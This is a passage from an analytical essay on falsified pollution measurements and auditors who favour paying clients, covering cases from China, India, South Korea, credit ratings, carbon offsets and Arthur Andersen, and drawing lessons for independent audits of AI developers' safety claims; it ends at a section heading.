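China opened a national carbon market for power stations in 2021. Each station has to hold permits for the carbon dioxide it emits, and it calculates its emissions partly from the carbon content of its coal. Its staff take coal samples and send them to a laboratory. Many stations pay a consultancy to help prepare their reports. Provincial authorities then have the reports verified, often by another consultancy.

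In March 2022, the environment ministry publicly named four firms. It accused one consultancy of altering and forging laboratory reports and of coaching power companies to send in fake coal samples, and a testing institute of issuing false results. It said the other two, which had worked as verifiers, had made only perfunctory checks and approved reports that were plainly wrong. Power stations had a financial motive to falsify results. A station without a laboratory result had to use a deliberately high default figure for its coal, so an invented result could reduce the number of permits it needed.

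The ministry had sent inspection teams to power stations and consultancies in late 2021. The teams traced coal data from the sample through the laboratory to the finished report, looking for mismatches. Rules that took effect in May 2024 introduced heavier fines and barred firms from both preparing and reviewing emissions reports in the same province.

Public authorities, rather than the power stations, had hired the verifiers, so the failure is harder to explain as clients corrupting the people they pay. Independent funding removes one reason to approve a bad report, but it doesn't ensure that verifiers check reports properly.

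### Clustering just below a limit

Statisticians can sometimes find signs of manipulation in the reported figures themselves. Suppose officials get credit for every day on which their city's pollution index is 100 or lower. Weather and traffic change the index, but they don't make 101 much rarer than 99, so accurate records should show about as many days just above the limit as just below it.

In the invented example below, an official has changed 18 readings from slightly above 100 to slightly below.

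| Reported index | Days in honest records | Days in altered records |
|---|---|---|
| 91–95 | 31 | 31 |
| 96–100 | 29 | 47 |
| 101–105 | 28 | 10 |
| 106–110 | 26 | 26 |

An official who wants to report more good days will usually start by altering the figures for days that narrowly missed the limit, because a change of two or three points is enough and few people will notice it. This leaves unusually many days just inside the limit and unusually few just outside it.

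Ghanem and Zhang (2014), in *'Effortless Perfection'*, looked for this pattern in the daily figures that Chinese cities reported between 2001 and 2010. Cities counted a day with an air pollution index of 100 or less as a "blue-sky day", and having more of these days helped officials in their evaluations. About half the cities reported figures for PM10 (small airborne particles) with a suspicious break at the cutoff.

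A break like this does not prove fraud. Officials who expect a reading of 103 might close factories for the day and bring the true figure down to 98. Rounding, or the formula that converts a concentration into an index, could also produce a break. Factory readings that cluster near the limit are easier to explain without fraud, because engineers often set their equipment to only just meet it. Researchers can check whether similar breaks appear at round numbers that carry no reward, and whether readings that officials don't control, such as satellite data, show the same pattern.

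Ghanem and Zhang also found that suspicious figures were more common on days when an anomaly was hardest to notice. This favours manipulation over factory closures as the explanation, since nobody would need to hide a real cut in pollution. They describe the evidence as suggestive, which seems right.

The test also misses large falsifications. If an official reports 60 on a day when the index was 160, the false figure is too far from the limit to add to the cluster just below it. The test would not work well on AI safety results today, because frontier developers release few models, each developer sets its own thresholds, and a developer may legitimately keep adjusting a model until it falls below a threshold.

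### What automated monitoring changed

China later replaced readings that local officials could alter with monitors that sent data automatically, which made it easier to measure the false reporting. *Can Technology Solve the Principal-Agent Problem?* (Greenstone, He, Jia and Liu, 2022) compared reported pollution just before and after the change. Reported PM10 rose by 35% immediately and stayed higher. Cities automated on different dates, and installing a new monitor does not make the air dirtier, so most of the increase probably reflects earlier under-reporting.

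Careless measurement or poor equipment may explain some of that under-reporting, but a shift of a third in one direction is hard to attribute to honest mistakes, which should raise readings about as often as they lower them. The gap was larger in poorer cities and in cities with dirtier air. After automation, people searched online more often for face masks and air filters, which suggests the old figures had led them to underestimate the danger.

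Automation may not work as well when the company being checked owns the monitor. *Monitoring Industrial Pollution in India* (Sudarshan, 2023) describes a trial in Surat, an industrial city in Gujarat, where researchers had already found that auditors gave false readings for the plants that paid them. The state regulator required several hundred plants, mostly textile factories burning coal and similar fuels, to install sensors in their chimneys. Researchers randomly chose which plants would install them first, so the others could serve as a comparison.

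The sensors estimated the concentration of particles in the smoke, *y*, from an electrical signal, *x*, using the equation *y* = *a* + *bx*. To find *a* and *b*, a technician took samples by hand, usually nine, and matched each one with the signal recorded at the same time.

Falsifying those samples also falsifies every later reading. Suppose *a* is zero and *b* should be 30. A signal of 8 then means 240 milligrams per cubic metre, well above Surat's limit of 150. If the technician records only half of each sample's true weight, *b* becomes 15 and the same smoke registers as 120. The plant now passes every hour without anyone touching the data again. Clustering would not reveal the fraud, because the error shrinks all the readings by the same proportion.

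Sudarshan reports that some sensors in Surat sent suspicious data early on, including flat lines, zeros and sudden unexplained drops, though not all of this was deliberate. The project team responded by encrypting the data, running automatic checks for odd patterns and making spot checks after calibration. They also separated the people who took the samples from the laboratory that weighed them, so neither knew enough to produce a convenient result.

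Continuous readings also exposed behaviour that visiting inspectors could not have seen. At one plant, emissions fell while officials were taking a sample by hand and were quite different the rest of the time. The official sample could have been accurate and still given the regulator almost no information about a normal day. We can't tell from one plant how common this was, but Volkswagen exploited the same weakness.

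Better data did not clearly reduce pollution in Surat. The plants with sensors emitted about 19 milligrams per cubic metre less than the others on average, but the standard error was 29, so the difference could easily be chance. This is probably because the regulator did little with the readings. It had promised escalating steps against the worst polluters, from a text message to a legal notice. It sent the messages, but plants with sensors were no more likely than the others to receive a legal notice or even a visit to test their emissions.

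According to Taiwan's government watchdog, the Control Yuan, people at the Formosa Plastics group systematically falsified emissions data from 2005 to 2011, and the courts convicted 14 of them. The group had also replaced software without reporting it. The case led the watchdog to review the rules for automatic monitoring.

Outside monitoring may sometimes affect pollution even without formal enforcement. US embassies used to measure air quality in cities around the world, until the Trump administration shut the monitors down to save money. *What Monitoring Does to Air Pollution* (Bae, 2026) summarises a study that used satellite data to compare pollution before and after the shutdown, and found that particle levels rose over the following months. The study could not establish why, but local officials may have felt some pressure from readings they could not control.

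### What the exposures have in common

The Volkswagen and Hino cases seem to show that independent measurement catches fraud and document review does not. Evidence from Taiwan offers some support for this. In the explanatory note to a draft law on testing (*環境檢驗測定法草案總說明*), Taiwan's Environmental Protection Administration describes unannounced inspections that sometimes found illegal emissions at plants whose regular reports showed compliance. The plants had paid for the tests in those reports, and the agency argued that this made it hard to guarantee the testers' independence.

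Documents exposed most of the fraud in South Korea and China. Investigators there caught measuring firms whose records placed one employee at several sites at once, and consultancies whose laboratory reports did not match the samples. Investigators could use old records to prove that someone had invented a reading three years earlier, but a new measurement at the chimney could not prove this because the smoke was gone.

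In all four cases, people exposed the fraud with evidence the company had not prepared for them, not just by reading the report it had submitted. That evidence included results from a drive on a public road, a test in the regulator's laboratory, a worker's schedule and a private message. The Volkswagen case also shows that an independent measurement can fail if the company knows exactly how it will work.

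An outsider checking AI safety results would therefore need to see the original test logs and repeat the test. The repeat should be run under conditions the developer did not expect.

These cases are a biased sample, though, because they include only frauds that somebody discovered. If road tests are good at catching defeat devices and nothing is good at catching some subtler trick, most known cases will involve defeat devices. Hino's falsification lasted at least 16 years before the company faced serious questions, and other companies may have done the same thing without ever attracting attention.

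Inspection figures also depend on who inspects and where. An OECD paper on South Korea, *Policies regulatory framework and enforcement for air quality management* (2020), reports that local governments found violations in 8.4% of their inspections in 2014, while the environment ministry found them in 28% of its own. A special ministry task force found them at 43.1% of the sites it visited. The task force concentrated on the largest polluters and on sites that had drawn frequent complaints, so these figures do not prove that national inspectors were five times as good at finding violations. But they suggest that a low detection rate is weak evidence of compliance.

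The automation study is less affected by this bias because it covered cities whether or not anyone suspected them of cheating. It is probably the best evidence here on how common false reporting can become when people benefit from the figures they produce. It does not show how common false reporting is among AI developers, who work under different pressures and publish far fewer numbers.

### The reforms and their effects

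South Korea tightened its control of measuring firms. Kang describes a new body to assess the firms and publish the results, and a planned national system to record each step of a measurement as it happens. A firm now loses its registration the first time officials catch it falsifying results, and its technicians can lose their qualifications for up to a year. Firms must also file documents about their contracts, which should make it easier to spot a firm that has taken on more work than it can do. Jeong reports in *Daejeon City Special Judicial Police Crack Down on 8 Companies* that in 2022 police in Daejeon found violations that included late filing of these documents.

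These changes gave officials more information about the contracts, but plants still had to find and pay their own measuring firms. The stricter penalties also worried city officials in Changwon, where the authorities expected to suspend five firms at once. The officials feared that plants would struggle to find replacements and that small businesses would face higher fees. The city asked the ministry to postpone fines for plants that could not find anyone to measure their emissions. AI auditing could have the same problem, because few firms are qualified and any that a regulator banned would be hard to replace.

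Officials also began to rely less on what plants reported. In April 2020, South Korea started publishing chimney readings from more than 600 sites in real time (Kim, *Over 600 Industrial Chimney Pollutants to Be Disclosed in Real-Time*). Inspectors in the country's south-east used vehicles that measure air quality as they drive to choose which sites to visit, and caught 44 violations (Asia Economy, *Nakdonggang Environmental Office Catches 44 Violations in Air Pollution Hotspots*). A July 2026 amendment created an explicit legal basis for using such vehicles and drones, according to a digest by the law firm Shin & Kim, *2026년 7월 기후환경 법규 업데이트 리포트* (2026).

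Yeosu itself was slower to improve. In 2020, a provincial assembly member was still complaining that the area had too few staff to inspect its air pollution, according to Lee's *Jeonnam Provincial Assembly Member Min Byung-dae Criticizes Health and Environment Research Institute*. By January 2024, five public bodies were taking their own measurements at suspected sites there, according to Asia Economy's *Yeosu City, Joint Inspection of Air Pollutant Emissions at Yeosu Industrial Complex*. None of this is a before-and-after test of whether false readings became rarer. A rise in recorded violations could mean more cheating or just better inspection.

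The vehicle reforms have a clearer record. After the Volkswagen scandal, South Korea began requiring on-road emissions tests, and from October 2018 these applied to all new vehicles before sale. The environment ministry's further checks on diesels found manipulated controls in cars from Mercedes-Benz, Nissan and Porsche, according to Asia Economy's *40,000 Diesel Cars from Benz, Nissan, and Porsche Emission Scandal*. One of the Nissan Qashqai's pollution controls stopped working when the air entering the engine was warmer than 35°C. The ministry found some of these cars by checking older models that used the same control logic as those it had already caught.

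The European Union also added road tests, starting with new types of car in September 2017. Its 2018 regulation on vehicle approval, which has applied since September 2020, requires national authorities to test a minimum number of cars already on the market. It also allows the European Commission to run its own tests and fine a manufacturer up to €30,000 per vehicle. Before this, as Yacobucci points out, European emissions standards applied only when a car was produced, so a manufacturer had little to fear once it had won approval.

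Roadside measurements have since shown that diesels approved under the road-test rules emit far less nitrogen oxide than the diesels just before them. That is good evidence that testing cars in realistic conditions changed what manufacturers built. It is weaker evidence that the 2018 regulation did, because many of the cleaner cars were on sale before it applied.

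## Do auditors go easy on the clients who pay them?

South Korean plants chose and paid the firms that measured their emissions, and many of those firms falsified results. In China, public authorities hired the carbon verifiers, but some verifiers still approved bad reports. Together, these cases leave it unclear how much bad auditing comes from clients paying their auditors.

Under an auditee-pays arrangement, a company hires and pays its own auditor. This is normal in company accounting and carbon trading, and six AI developers have agreed to do the same under the White House accord. The danger is auditor capture, in which the auditor comes to favour findings that suit the client, deliberately or not. Researchers who looked for capture in other industries usually found it, though the effect is often smaller on average than the scandals suggest.

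### How payment can soften an audit

An auditor who reports a serious problem may lose next year's contract. *Customer-Driven Misconduct* (Bennett, Pierce and colleagues, 2013) found that drivers in New York State whose cars failed an emissions test were 11% less likely to return to the same garage the following year. The state fixes the price of a test, at about $27 around New York City and $11 elsewhere, but the owner of a 2006 Jeep Grand Cherokee might spend more than $2,200 a year on servicing and repairs. A garage therefore has a good reason to keep the driver happy, even if the driver never asks for a favour.

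AI developers have a similar hold over testers, even when no money changes hands, because they decide who gets access to the next model.

Clients can also shop for leniency. Suppose ten auditors all report their honest opinions, but one is easier to satisfy. Companies that expect trouble will look for that auditor, whose business grows while the strict ones lose work. Reports become more lenient on average, although no auditor has changed a finding. Credit rating agencies, which grade how likely borrowers are to repay, have gained business from leniency in this way. After Moody's and Fitch recalibrated their ratings and their clients' grades improved, both agencies earned larger fees and gained market share, according to *Do Rating Agencies Benefit*.

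Price competition can make audits worse even when auditors have no wish to please their clients. In Gujarat, auditors had to visit each plant three times a year, measure its pollution and have a laboratory analyse the samples. Plants that hired their own auditors reported paying about 24,000 rupees on average, or roughly $500. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) estimates that this was less than the work cost at most plants, and infers that auditors often skipped measurements and filled in the readings some other way. Buyers of AI audits can also watch for prices too low to cover the work. Brundage and colleagues put the cost of even the most limited audit at $300,000 or more, so an audit priced at a tenth of that probably includes little testing.

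Some auditors also sell their clients other services, which can be worth more than the audit. The New York garages, for example, earn far more from repairs than from tests. Short and Toffel's *The Integrity of Private Third-Party Compliance Monitoring* reviews research on auditors in several fields and concludes that they tend to be more lenient when they have something else to sell to the company they are checking. Several leading AI developers already buy computer-security services from outside firms. If one of these firms also audited its client's safety claims, it would risk losing the security contract.

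The last mechanism is unconscious bias. In *Why Good Accountants Do Bad Audits*, Bazerman, Loewenstein and Moore (2002) argue that it leads honest accountants to produce many biased audits. People who want a conclusion to be true look harder for flaws in the evidence against it than in the evidence for it. The bias is stronger when the evidence is ambiguous, when the auditor feels close to the client, and when the auditor only has to approve someone else's figure rather than produce a new one.

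AI auditors could easily favor their clients without noticing. When a model fails a dangerous task, the auditor has to decide from the transcript whether it lacked the ability, refused, or gave up because a tool broke. The developer has already offered an interpretation, and an auditor who accepts it in every doubtful case could sincerely believe each decision was right. Threatening auditors with punishment would do little good, because people can't easily correct a bias they don't notice. Changing the auditor's relationship with the client might help more.

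### Vehicle testers with nearby rivals

If fear of losing customers makes auditors lenient, auditors with more competitors should pass more clients. Bennett and colleagues tested this with 28 million emissions tests from 11,423 New York garages between 2007 and 2010. They counted each garage's rivals within 0.2 miles, about two city blocks, and compared pass rates for cars of the same make, model, age and mileage.

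Each additional rival raised a garage's pass rate by between 0.07 and 0.09 percentage points. Because 93% of cars passed anyway, about 7,000 out of 100,000 would normally fail. One more rival nearby would lead garages to pass roughly 70 of those, or about one in every 100 cars that should have failed. The first rival had about three times this average effect, and pass rates kept rising until a garage had around six rivals.

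Garages in busy areas might pass more cars because the cars there are better maintained, or because the garages learn legitimate repair techniques from each other. To check, the researchers looked at garages that test only their own organisation's vehicles, such as a police department's, and so can't lose customers. Their pass rates did not rise when there were more garages nearby.

Stronger evidence of cheating comes from a quirk of the rules. A mechanic can erase a car's stored fault codes just before a test, but the car must then be driven for a while before its computer completes its self-checks. New York allowed two incomplete checks for cars from model years 1996 to 2000 but only one for newer cars, so the trick was easier with older cars. Each extra rival raised the pass rate of the older cars by about 0.25 percentage points and had almost no effect on newer ones, a pattern that honest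 repairs would be unlikely to produce.

New garages responded to nearby rivals about four times as strongly as established garages did. They had few regular customers, and because the state fixed prices, they couldn't offer discounts to attract more. A new AI auditing firm looking for its first contracts could be in much the same position.

All these garages charged the owners of the cars they tested, except those that tested their own fleets. The study is therefore very good evidence about competition for clients, but it can't show how the same garages would behave if the state paid them.

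### Factory audits and who paid for them

Big clothing and toy brands often send auditors to their suppliers' factories to check for child labour, blocked fire exits and unpaid wages. Either the brand or the factory pays for the audit. *Monitoring Global Supply Chains* (Short, Toffel and Hugill, 2016) uses one large auditing company's records of 16,795 audits of 5,819 factories in 66 countries between 2004 and 2009.

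Auditors reported 8% fewer violations when the factory or its agent paid. The average fell from 6.5 violations to 5.9. The researchers compared audits of the same factory at different times, so permanent differences between factories can't explain the gap. One company did all the audits, so differences between auditing companies can't explain it either.

Who paid for an audit was not random, though, and the researchers included it only as a background factor in a study of other things. The brands nearly always decided who would pay. Interviews suggested that they did not base the decision on a factory's record, but a brand that cares strongly about working conditions might both pay for its own audits and press the auditors to be thorough. The analysis adjusted for each brand's home country but not for the individual brand, so some of the 8% could be due to stricter brands.

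But the factories seem to have rarely chosen their auditors, even when they paid for the audits. A factory that could also choose among auditors might have received an easier audit than these figures suggest.

Other influences were about as strong as payment. Auditors reported 4% fewer violations when the team included someone who had audited the same factory before, which is consistent with familiarity making auditors more sympathetic. All-female teams reported about 6% more violations than all-male teams. A team whose best-trained member had taken nine of the company's courses instead of two reported roughly one more violation per audit, a larger difference than that associated with payment. An AI developer or regulator that fixed the payment problem but sent poorly trained auditors could easily lose all the benefit.

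Palmarozzo, Short and Toffel (2020), in *Auditor Independence and Outsourcing*, studied a global clothing brand and found that its own staff auditors outperformed independent outside ones. The staff auditors worked for the brand, which wanted to know about problems at its suppliers. This suggests that auditors work better for someone who wants to find problems. It does not mean that AI developers' internal testers are more trustworthy than outsiders, because a developer testing its own model is like a supplier auditing its own factory.

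### Bond ratings before and after 1974

The credit-rating industry provides a rare example of an auditor changing who pays it. Moody's and Standard & Poor's (S&P) both rate bonds, which are loans that investors can trade. Moody's began charging the companies that issue bonds in 1970. S&P kept charging investors until July 1974, when it also began charging issuers.

*Does It Matter Who Pays for Bond Ratings?* (Jiang, Stanford and Xie, 2011) compared Moody's and S&P's ratings of the same corporate bonds issued between 1971 and 1978. Before S&P began charging bond issuers for ratings, Moody's gave higher ratings than S&P. Afterwards, S&P's ratings rose until the difference disappeared. An improving economy should have raised Moody's ratings of the same bonds too, leaving the gap in place.

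Ratings rose by an average of about 20% of a category, as if one bond in five had moved up a full category. Investors accepted interest rates about a tenth of a percentage point lower, which saved the average issuer $51,000 a year in 1974 dollars.

This doesn't prove that S&P's new ratings were wrong. S&P might have been too harsh before, or issuers might have given it better information once they were paying. But its ratings rose only for bonds whose issuers probably paid higher fees or had more reason to want a better grade, which gave S&P more to gain from being generous. Better information should have raised ratings on a wider range of bonds.

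More recent research supports this. Mählmann (2011), in *Is There a Relationship Benefit in Credit Ratings?*, found that companies with a longer relationship with their rating agency had better ratings than similar companies, but were no less likely to default. Investors seem to have noticed, since they paid less for these companies' bonds than the ratings justified. Duflo and colleagues also cite a study by Strobl and Xia that compared an issuer-paid agency with an investor-paid one. The gap between their ratings of the same company was wider when the issuer-paid agency had more business at stake.

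Progressive Policy Institute's *Credit Rating Agencies Sending a Clear Signal* (2020) argues that issuer-paid ratings give investors a stronger and less biased signal than the alternatives. It points out that even for mortgage securities in the 2008 crisis, higher-rated debt defaulted less often over ten years. This is evidence that the ratings contained real information, but it can't rule out inflated grades. If an agency raised every grade by one step, the safest bonds would still have the highest grades. An AI developer has to decide whether a model is above or below a fixed limit, so slightly inflated ratings matter even if the auditor ranks all the models correctly.

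Changing who pays the auditor can also introduce a new bias. *Conflict of Interests in Investor-paid Credit Ratings* (Fazeli, 2020) found that Egan-Jones, a rating agency paid by investors, tended to upgrade bonds with higher yields. Regulations make some investors hold more capital against low-rated bonds, so those who want risky, high-yielding bonds benefit from generous ratings. Anyone choosing a new payer for AI audits would need to consider which results would benefit that payer.

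### An experiment on hiring and firing

Historical comparisons leave room for other explanations, so accounting researchers have also tested the question in small laboratory markets. Mayhew and Pike (2004), in *Does investor selection of auditors enhance auditor independence?*, varied who could hire and fire the auditor and directly measured how often auditors violated their independence. Auditors did so less often when investors did the hiring and firing than when managers did.

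Because the experimenters controlled the rules, the difference could not have come from the history of a real company. But participants in a laboratory have no office to keep open and no ten-year friendship with the finance director, so the experiment might understate the pressure on real auditors. They also have no professional licence to lose, so it might instead overstate that pressure. The experiment tested the power to choose an auditor, which investors could have even if the company still paid the bill.

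### Carbon offsets

Carbon offsetting requires judgements more like those in AI safety than a tailpipe test does. A company that wants to compensate for its emissions can buy credits from a project that claims to have prevented a tonne of carbon dioxide for each credit sold. The number of credits a forest project deserves depends on how much forest would have disappeared without it, which nobody can measure directly. The project's developer estimates this amount and hires an auditor to review the estimate, and a registry issues the credits.

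Cynthia Giles, who co-wrote a 2025 editorial in Science on these audits, counted more than 100 judgements by auditors in a single audit, according to Mongabay's *Independent auditors overvalue credits of carbon projects, study finds* (2025). Small biases in these judgements can add up. If 20 of them each inflated the total by 1%, the project would receive about 22% too many credits (1.01²⁰ ≈ 1.22).

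Some errors are much less subtle. *Flawed third-party audits undermine the credibility of carbon offset markets*, an editorial by Giles and Coglianese (2025), reports that one auditor accepted that a forest project had no risk of fire after personally seeing unattended fires across the site. Transparency International U.S.'s *Auditing Carbon Offsets* (2025) reports that auditors approved large Chinese wind and hydropower projects on the basis that they depended on carbon credits, although many already had state-backed finance and would probably have gone ahead anyway.

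Giles and Coglianese examined 95 projects registered with Verra, the largest voluntary carbon registry. Verra or published research had already found that these projects claimed far too many credits. Of the 33 auditors Verra had approved at the end of 2024, 21 had audited at least one of them. Giles and Coglianese conclude that the system is more to blame than a few bad firms.

Verra objected in *Beyond the Headlines* that the 95 projects were less than 4% of its total, that Giles and Coglianese had picked them because they were bad, and that just four auditors handled most of the validations with problems. Some of the cookstove projects involved alleged fraud by the developer's former chief executive, which an auditor might reasonably have missed. Verra had also suspended four auditors over 37 rice-growing projects. It noted that the party seeking certification pays in most industries, and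 asked who else would.

Giles and Coglianese answered, in replies reprinted in REDD-Monitor's *Caveat emptor*, that they had never called the sample representative. They wanted to know whether a few auditors were responsible for the worst cases. But the 95 projects involved 305 audits, and 305 audits of good projects might also have involved most of the auditors in the market. Verra's figure has a similar weakness, because the four auditors with the most bad projects may simply be the four with the most projects.

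Neither side compared these auditors with auditors paid by someone other than the client. The offset evidence therefore shows that client-paid audits failed to stop serious exaggeration, but not how much of that failure resulted from clients paying the auditors. Poor methods and missing data could explain much of it. Verra, the registry, also has an interest in approving credits because its fees depend on how many a project registers.

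In most carbon credit programmes, developers still hire and pay their auditors directly, according to the most recent survey of this market, ICVCM's *Continuous Improvement Work Program report* (2026). ICVCM sets quality standards for carbon credits, and its report collects the views of auditors, developers, registries and other participants who met between September 2025 and February 2026. Participants recommended stricter rules on fees and repeat engagements. They also wanted guidance on how many days an audit should take, to discourage developers from underpaying for it. They discussed other ways of paying auditors but did not recommend any.

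### Which studies isolate payment?

The table ranks these studies by how well they separate payment from other possible causes. The studies address slightly different questions, so a large sample or a dramatic result is a poor guide to which one provides the best evidence about payment.

| Rank | Study | What differed | Result | Main weakness as evidence on payment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Jiang and colleagues, bond ratings | One agency switched from charging investors to charging issuers | Ratings rose by about 20% of a category | One agency and one switch |
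| 2 | Short and colleagues, factory audits | The factory or the brand paid | 8% fewer violations when the factory paid | Brands that paid may have demanded stricter audits |
| 3 | Mayhew and Pike, laboratory market | Managers or investors chose the auditor | Fewer violations of independence when investors chose | Tests the power to hire, in an artificial setting |
| 4 | Bennett and colleagues, vehicle tests | Number of nearby rivals | Each rival let through about 1 in 100 cars that should have failed | Nearly all the garages depended on paying customers |
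| 5 | Mählmann, bond ratings | Length of the client relationship | Better ratings without fewer defaults | Long-standing clients may differ in other ways |
| 6 | Giles and Coglianese, carbon offsets | Nothing; all the developers paid | 21 of 33 auditors had approved inflated projects | No comparison group |

The laboratory experiment is the best evidence here on who should choose the auditor, because it changed nothing else. A randomized trial in Gujarat could have been strong evidence both on that question and on whether auditors go easy on the clients who pay them, but it changed the payment, the choice of auditor and the checks on auditors all at once, which makes their effects hard to separate.

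The two best studies of payment itself found fairly modest effects, which is somewhat reassuring, but averages can hide large effects in the cases that matter. S&P's ratings rose by a fifth of a category on average, but the rise was confined to the bonds with the strongest conflicts of interest. An AI auditor might likewise report accurately on a model that is far from any safety limit and become lenient only when a strict finding would delay a valuable release.

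### Is a good reputation enough?

The main argument for continuing to let clients pay their auditors is that auditors have reputations to protect. A client hires an auditor partly so that other people will believe the result, and few people will believe a report from a firm known for approving anything. An auditor caught helping one client would therefore lose many others.

How well this works depends on the chance of getting caught. Suppose a strict report would cost an auditor a client worth $1 million, and a lenient one has a 5% chance of being exposed. The auditor gains from being lenient unless exposure would cost it more than $20 million, because 5% of $20 million is $1 million. A large firm with hundreds of clients may well have that much to lose, but a small one may not. If the chance of exposure falls to 1%, the loss would have to exceed $100 million.

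*What Does Reputation Buy?* (2013), by the economists who ran the Gujarat trial, found that the more accurate auditors there appeared to earn more from both audits and consulting, although the estimates were imprecise. Plants that used them also received fewer costly penalties. The economists suggest that the regulator trusted these auditors, and that some plants would pay extra for a report the regulator believed. The result is encouraging, but reputation can reward accuracy in this way only if the regulator can tell good auditors from bad ones.

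Having fewer auditors might also protect quality. Bennett and colleagues cite theoretical work suggesting that a single auditor could be more honest than two, because a dissatisfied client couldn't switch to another. They also cite Becker and Milbourn, who found that bond ratings rose after a third large agency entered the market. Bennett and colleagues' own results fit this theory, as a garage's first nearby rival had the biggest effect.

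But clients can still have a choice of auditor in a concentrated market. ICVCM reports that ten organisations carried out about 99% of recent verifications under the Clean Development Mechanism, an older United Nations carbon-credit scheme. A project developer that disliked one of them could try the other nine. A New York garage also has many other drivers to serve if it loses one, whereas an AI auditor may have only half a dozen possible clients. With so few AI developers, a shortage of auditors would not necessarily give auditors power over their clients.

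Arthur Andersen is the hardest case for the argument that concern for reputation keeps auditors honest. It was one of the world's five largest accounting firms, with about 85,000 employees and annual revenue of more than $9 billion. In 2000 it earned about $52 million from the energy company Enron, $25 million for auditing and $27 million for other services, which was well under 1% of its revenue. A firm that cared only about its total future income should not have risked its reputation for Enron.

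Andersen had also received a warning. In early 1998, another client, the rubbish-collection company Waste Management, admitted that it had greatly overstated its profits for years in accounts that Andersen had approved. American regulators did not penalise Andersen until June 2001, when it paid $7 million. Meanwhile, Andersen went on approving Enron's misleading accounts. When Carl Bass, one of Andersen's accounting specialists, objected to some of Enron's methods, Enron complained and Andersen took him off the account.

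Enron collapsed in December 2001. Staff at its auditor, Arthur Andersen, had shredded documents about the audit. A jury convicted the firm of obstructing justice in June 2002, and it soon stopped auditing public companies. The Supreme Court overturned the conviction in 2005.

Clients did abandon Andersen, so its reputation had been valuable, but the threat of losing it had failed to prevent the bad audits. One likely reason is that the reputation belonged to the whole firm, while Enron mattered mostly to the partners in Houston. It was a minor customer for Andersen worldwide but an enormous one for them, and they expected its fees to keep growing. They would have felt the loss of Enron immediately, whereas the damage from a scandal would fall on thousands of colleagues and might never come.

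We can't tell from one disaster how often reputation fails, since auditors who resist a client's pressure rarely make the news. Andersen's collapse also wasn't purely a market punishment, because the criminal case alone would have driven clients away. But the case is enough to reject the idea that a famous name makes other safeguards unnecessary. American lawmakers evidently agreed. In 2002 they created a body to oversee auditors and restricted the other services auditors could sell to the companies they audit. However, they let companies keep paying their own auditors and, as Duflo and colleagues note, rejected a proposal to make companies change auditors regularly, even though three former heads of the securities regulator supported it.

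Reputation is likely to be a weaker safeguard in AI than in accounting. A company with false accounts eventually runs out of money, and investors then ask who signed the accounts. If an auditor wrongly agrees that a model can't help build a weapon, the mistake may stay hidden for years because nobody tries to build one with it, or come to light only through a catastrophe. Outsiders can seldom repeat the test. Reputation would restrain auditors much more if somebody regularly checked their work, and if the staff who handled a client's audit did not depend on that client for pay or promotion.

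## What happened when Gujarat changed who chose and paid its auditors?

In 2009, the pollution regulator in Gujarat, an industrial state in western India, stopped letting some plants choose and pay their own auditors and began checking the auditors' work. Duflo and colleagues designed the change with the regulator and ran it for two years as a randomized trial. A lottery decided which plants moved to the new system, so later differences between them and the other plants in the trial were probably due to the change. Auditors gave about 80% fewer false passes under the new system, and the plants they audited polluted less.

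### The old system

Gujarat has about 5% of India's population but 19% of its manufacturing output, and its Pollution Control Board regulates about 20,000 plants. In 1996, the state's High Court required plants with a high potential for pollution to submit an outside audit every year. The most polluting plants had to use engineering colleges or similar institutions as auditors. The next tier, which the trial studied, hired private audit firms.

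The court had foreseen that auditors might favour their clients. Each audit team needed members with degrees in engineering, chemistry and biology, and had to renew its certificate every two years. A team could audit at most 15 plants a year, and a firm could audit the same plant for at most three years in a row. Auditors who filed inaccurate reports could lose their certificates. Gujarat therefore already required plants to change auditors regularly, a rule that American lawmakers considered and rejected after Enron.

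Despite these safeguards, nobody trusted the reports. Auditors and plants told the researchers that a report could cost as little as 10,000 rupees (about $200), whereas a proper audit of a textile plant cost roughly 40,000 rupees. Board officials thought the reports were too inaccurate to use for enforcement and gave them only a cursory review. Companies asked the High Court to scrap the scheme because the board didn't follow up on the audits, but they lost.

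### What the trial changed

The trial covered 473 small and medium-sized plants, mostly textile plants, around Ahmedabad and Surat. The lottery put 233 in the new system and left 240 in the old one.

Under the new system, a plant had to accept the auditor that the researchers assigned to it at random. The researchers invited every certified private audit firm to take part, and more applied than were needed. They gave more plants to firms with more audit teams.

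A central pool paid auditors a flat 45,000 rupees per audit, while plants in the old system reported paying about 24,000 on average. The researchers set the fee at the estimated cost of taking and analysing the samples, plus a small profit margin. Money raised for the study funded the pool, so the trial did not test whether plants would pay into one.

Staff from engineering colleges also repeated 20% of the auditors' readings in unannounced visits, known as backchecks. They measured the same pollutants at the same points in the plant, usually about ten days after the auditor. The colleges audited only the most polluting tier of plants, so they weren't competing with the private firms for clients. Auditors knew backchecks would happen but not where. In the first year, the researchers specified no penalty for inaccurate readings, although auditors may have worried about losing their place in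 the scheme.

In the second year, the researchers kept all of this and tied auditors' pay to their accuracy.

### How the accuracy formula worked

The pay formula started from the gap between an auditor's reading and the backcheck reading for the same pollutant. It divided the gap by the standard deviation of the backcheck readings, a measure of how widely they varied, so that pollutants measured in different units could share one scale:

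score for one pollutant = (auditor's reading − backcheck reading) ÷ standard deviation of backcheck readings

The researchers averaged each auditor's scores for six water measures and, separately, for three air pollutants. The auditor's overall score was the average of those two results. A score of zero meant the auditor's readings matched the backchecks on average, and a negative score meant they were too low.

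Suppose an auditor reports an organic pollution level of 28 milligrams per litre in a plant's waste water, just under the limit of 30, but the backcheck measures 231. The standard deviation for this measure was about 203 at plants whose waste water received no further treatment. The auditor's score is (28 − 231) ÷ 203, or −1.0.

If the auditor's other five water scores are −0.4, −0.3, −0.1, 0 and 0, the water average is −0.3. If the three air scores are −0.8, −0.6 and −0.1, the air average is −0.5. The overall score is −0.4, so this auditor's readings are typically too low by 0.4 standard deviations.

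Pay depended on how this score compared with other auditors' scores. The least accurate quarter received 35,000 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the more accurate half 52,500, which kept the average at 45,000. If a score of −0.4 fell in the least accurate quarter, the auditor in the example would receive 35,000. Moving into the more accurate half would add 17,500 rupees per audit, or 262,500 a year for a team with the maximum of 15 plants.

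The formula lets errors in opposite directions cancel out. This is fair to honest auditors, because a plant's pollution varies from day to day, so even an accurate reading can differ from a backcheck ten days later. But an auditor could also underreport an illegal reading for one pollutant and offset the error by overstating a harmless reading for another. And because auditors are ranked against each other, half of them would receive the top rate even if every one of them falsified readings.

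### What auditors reported under the old system

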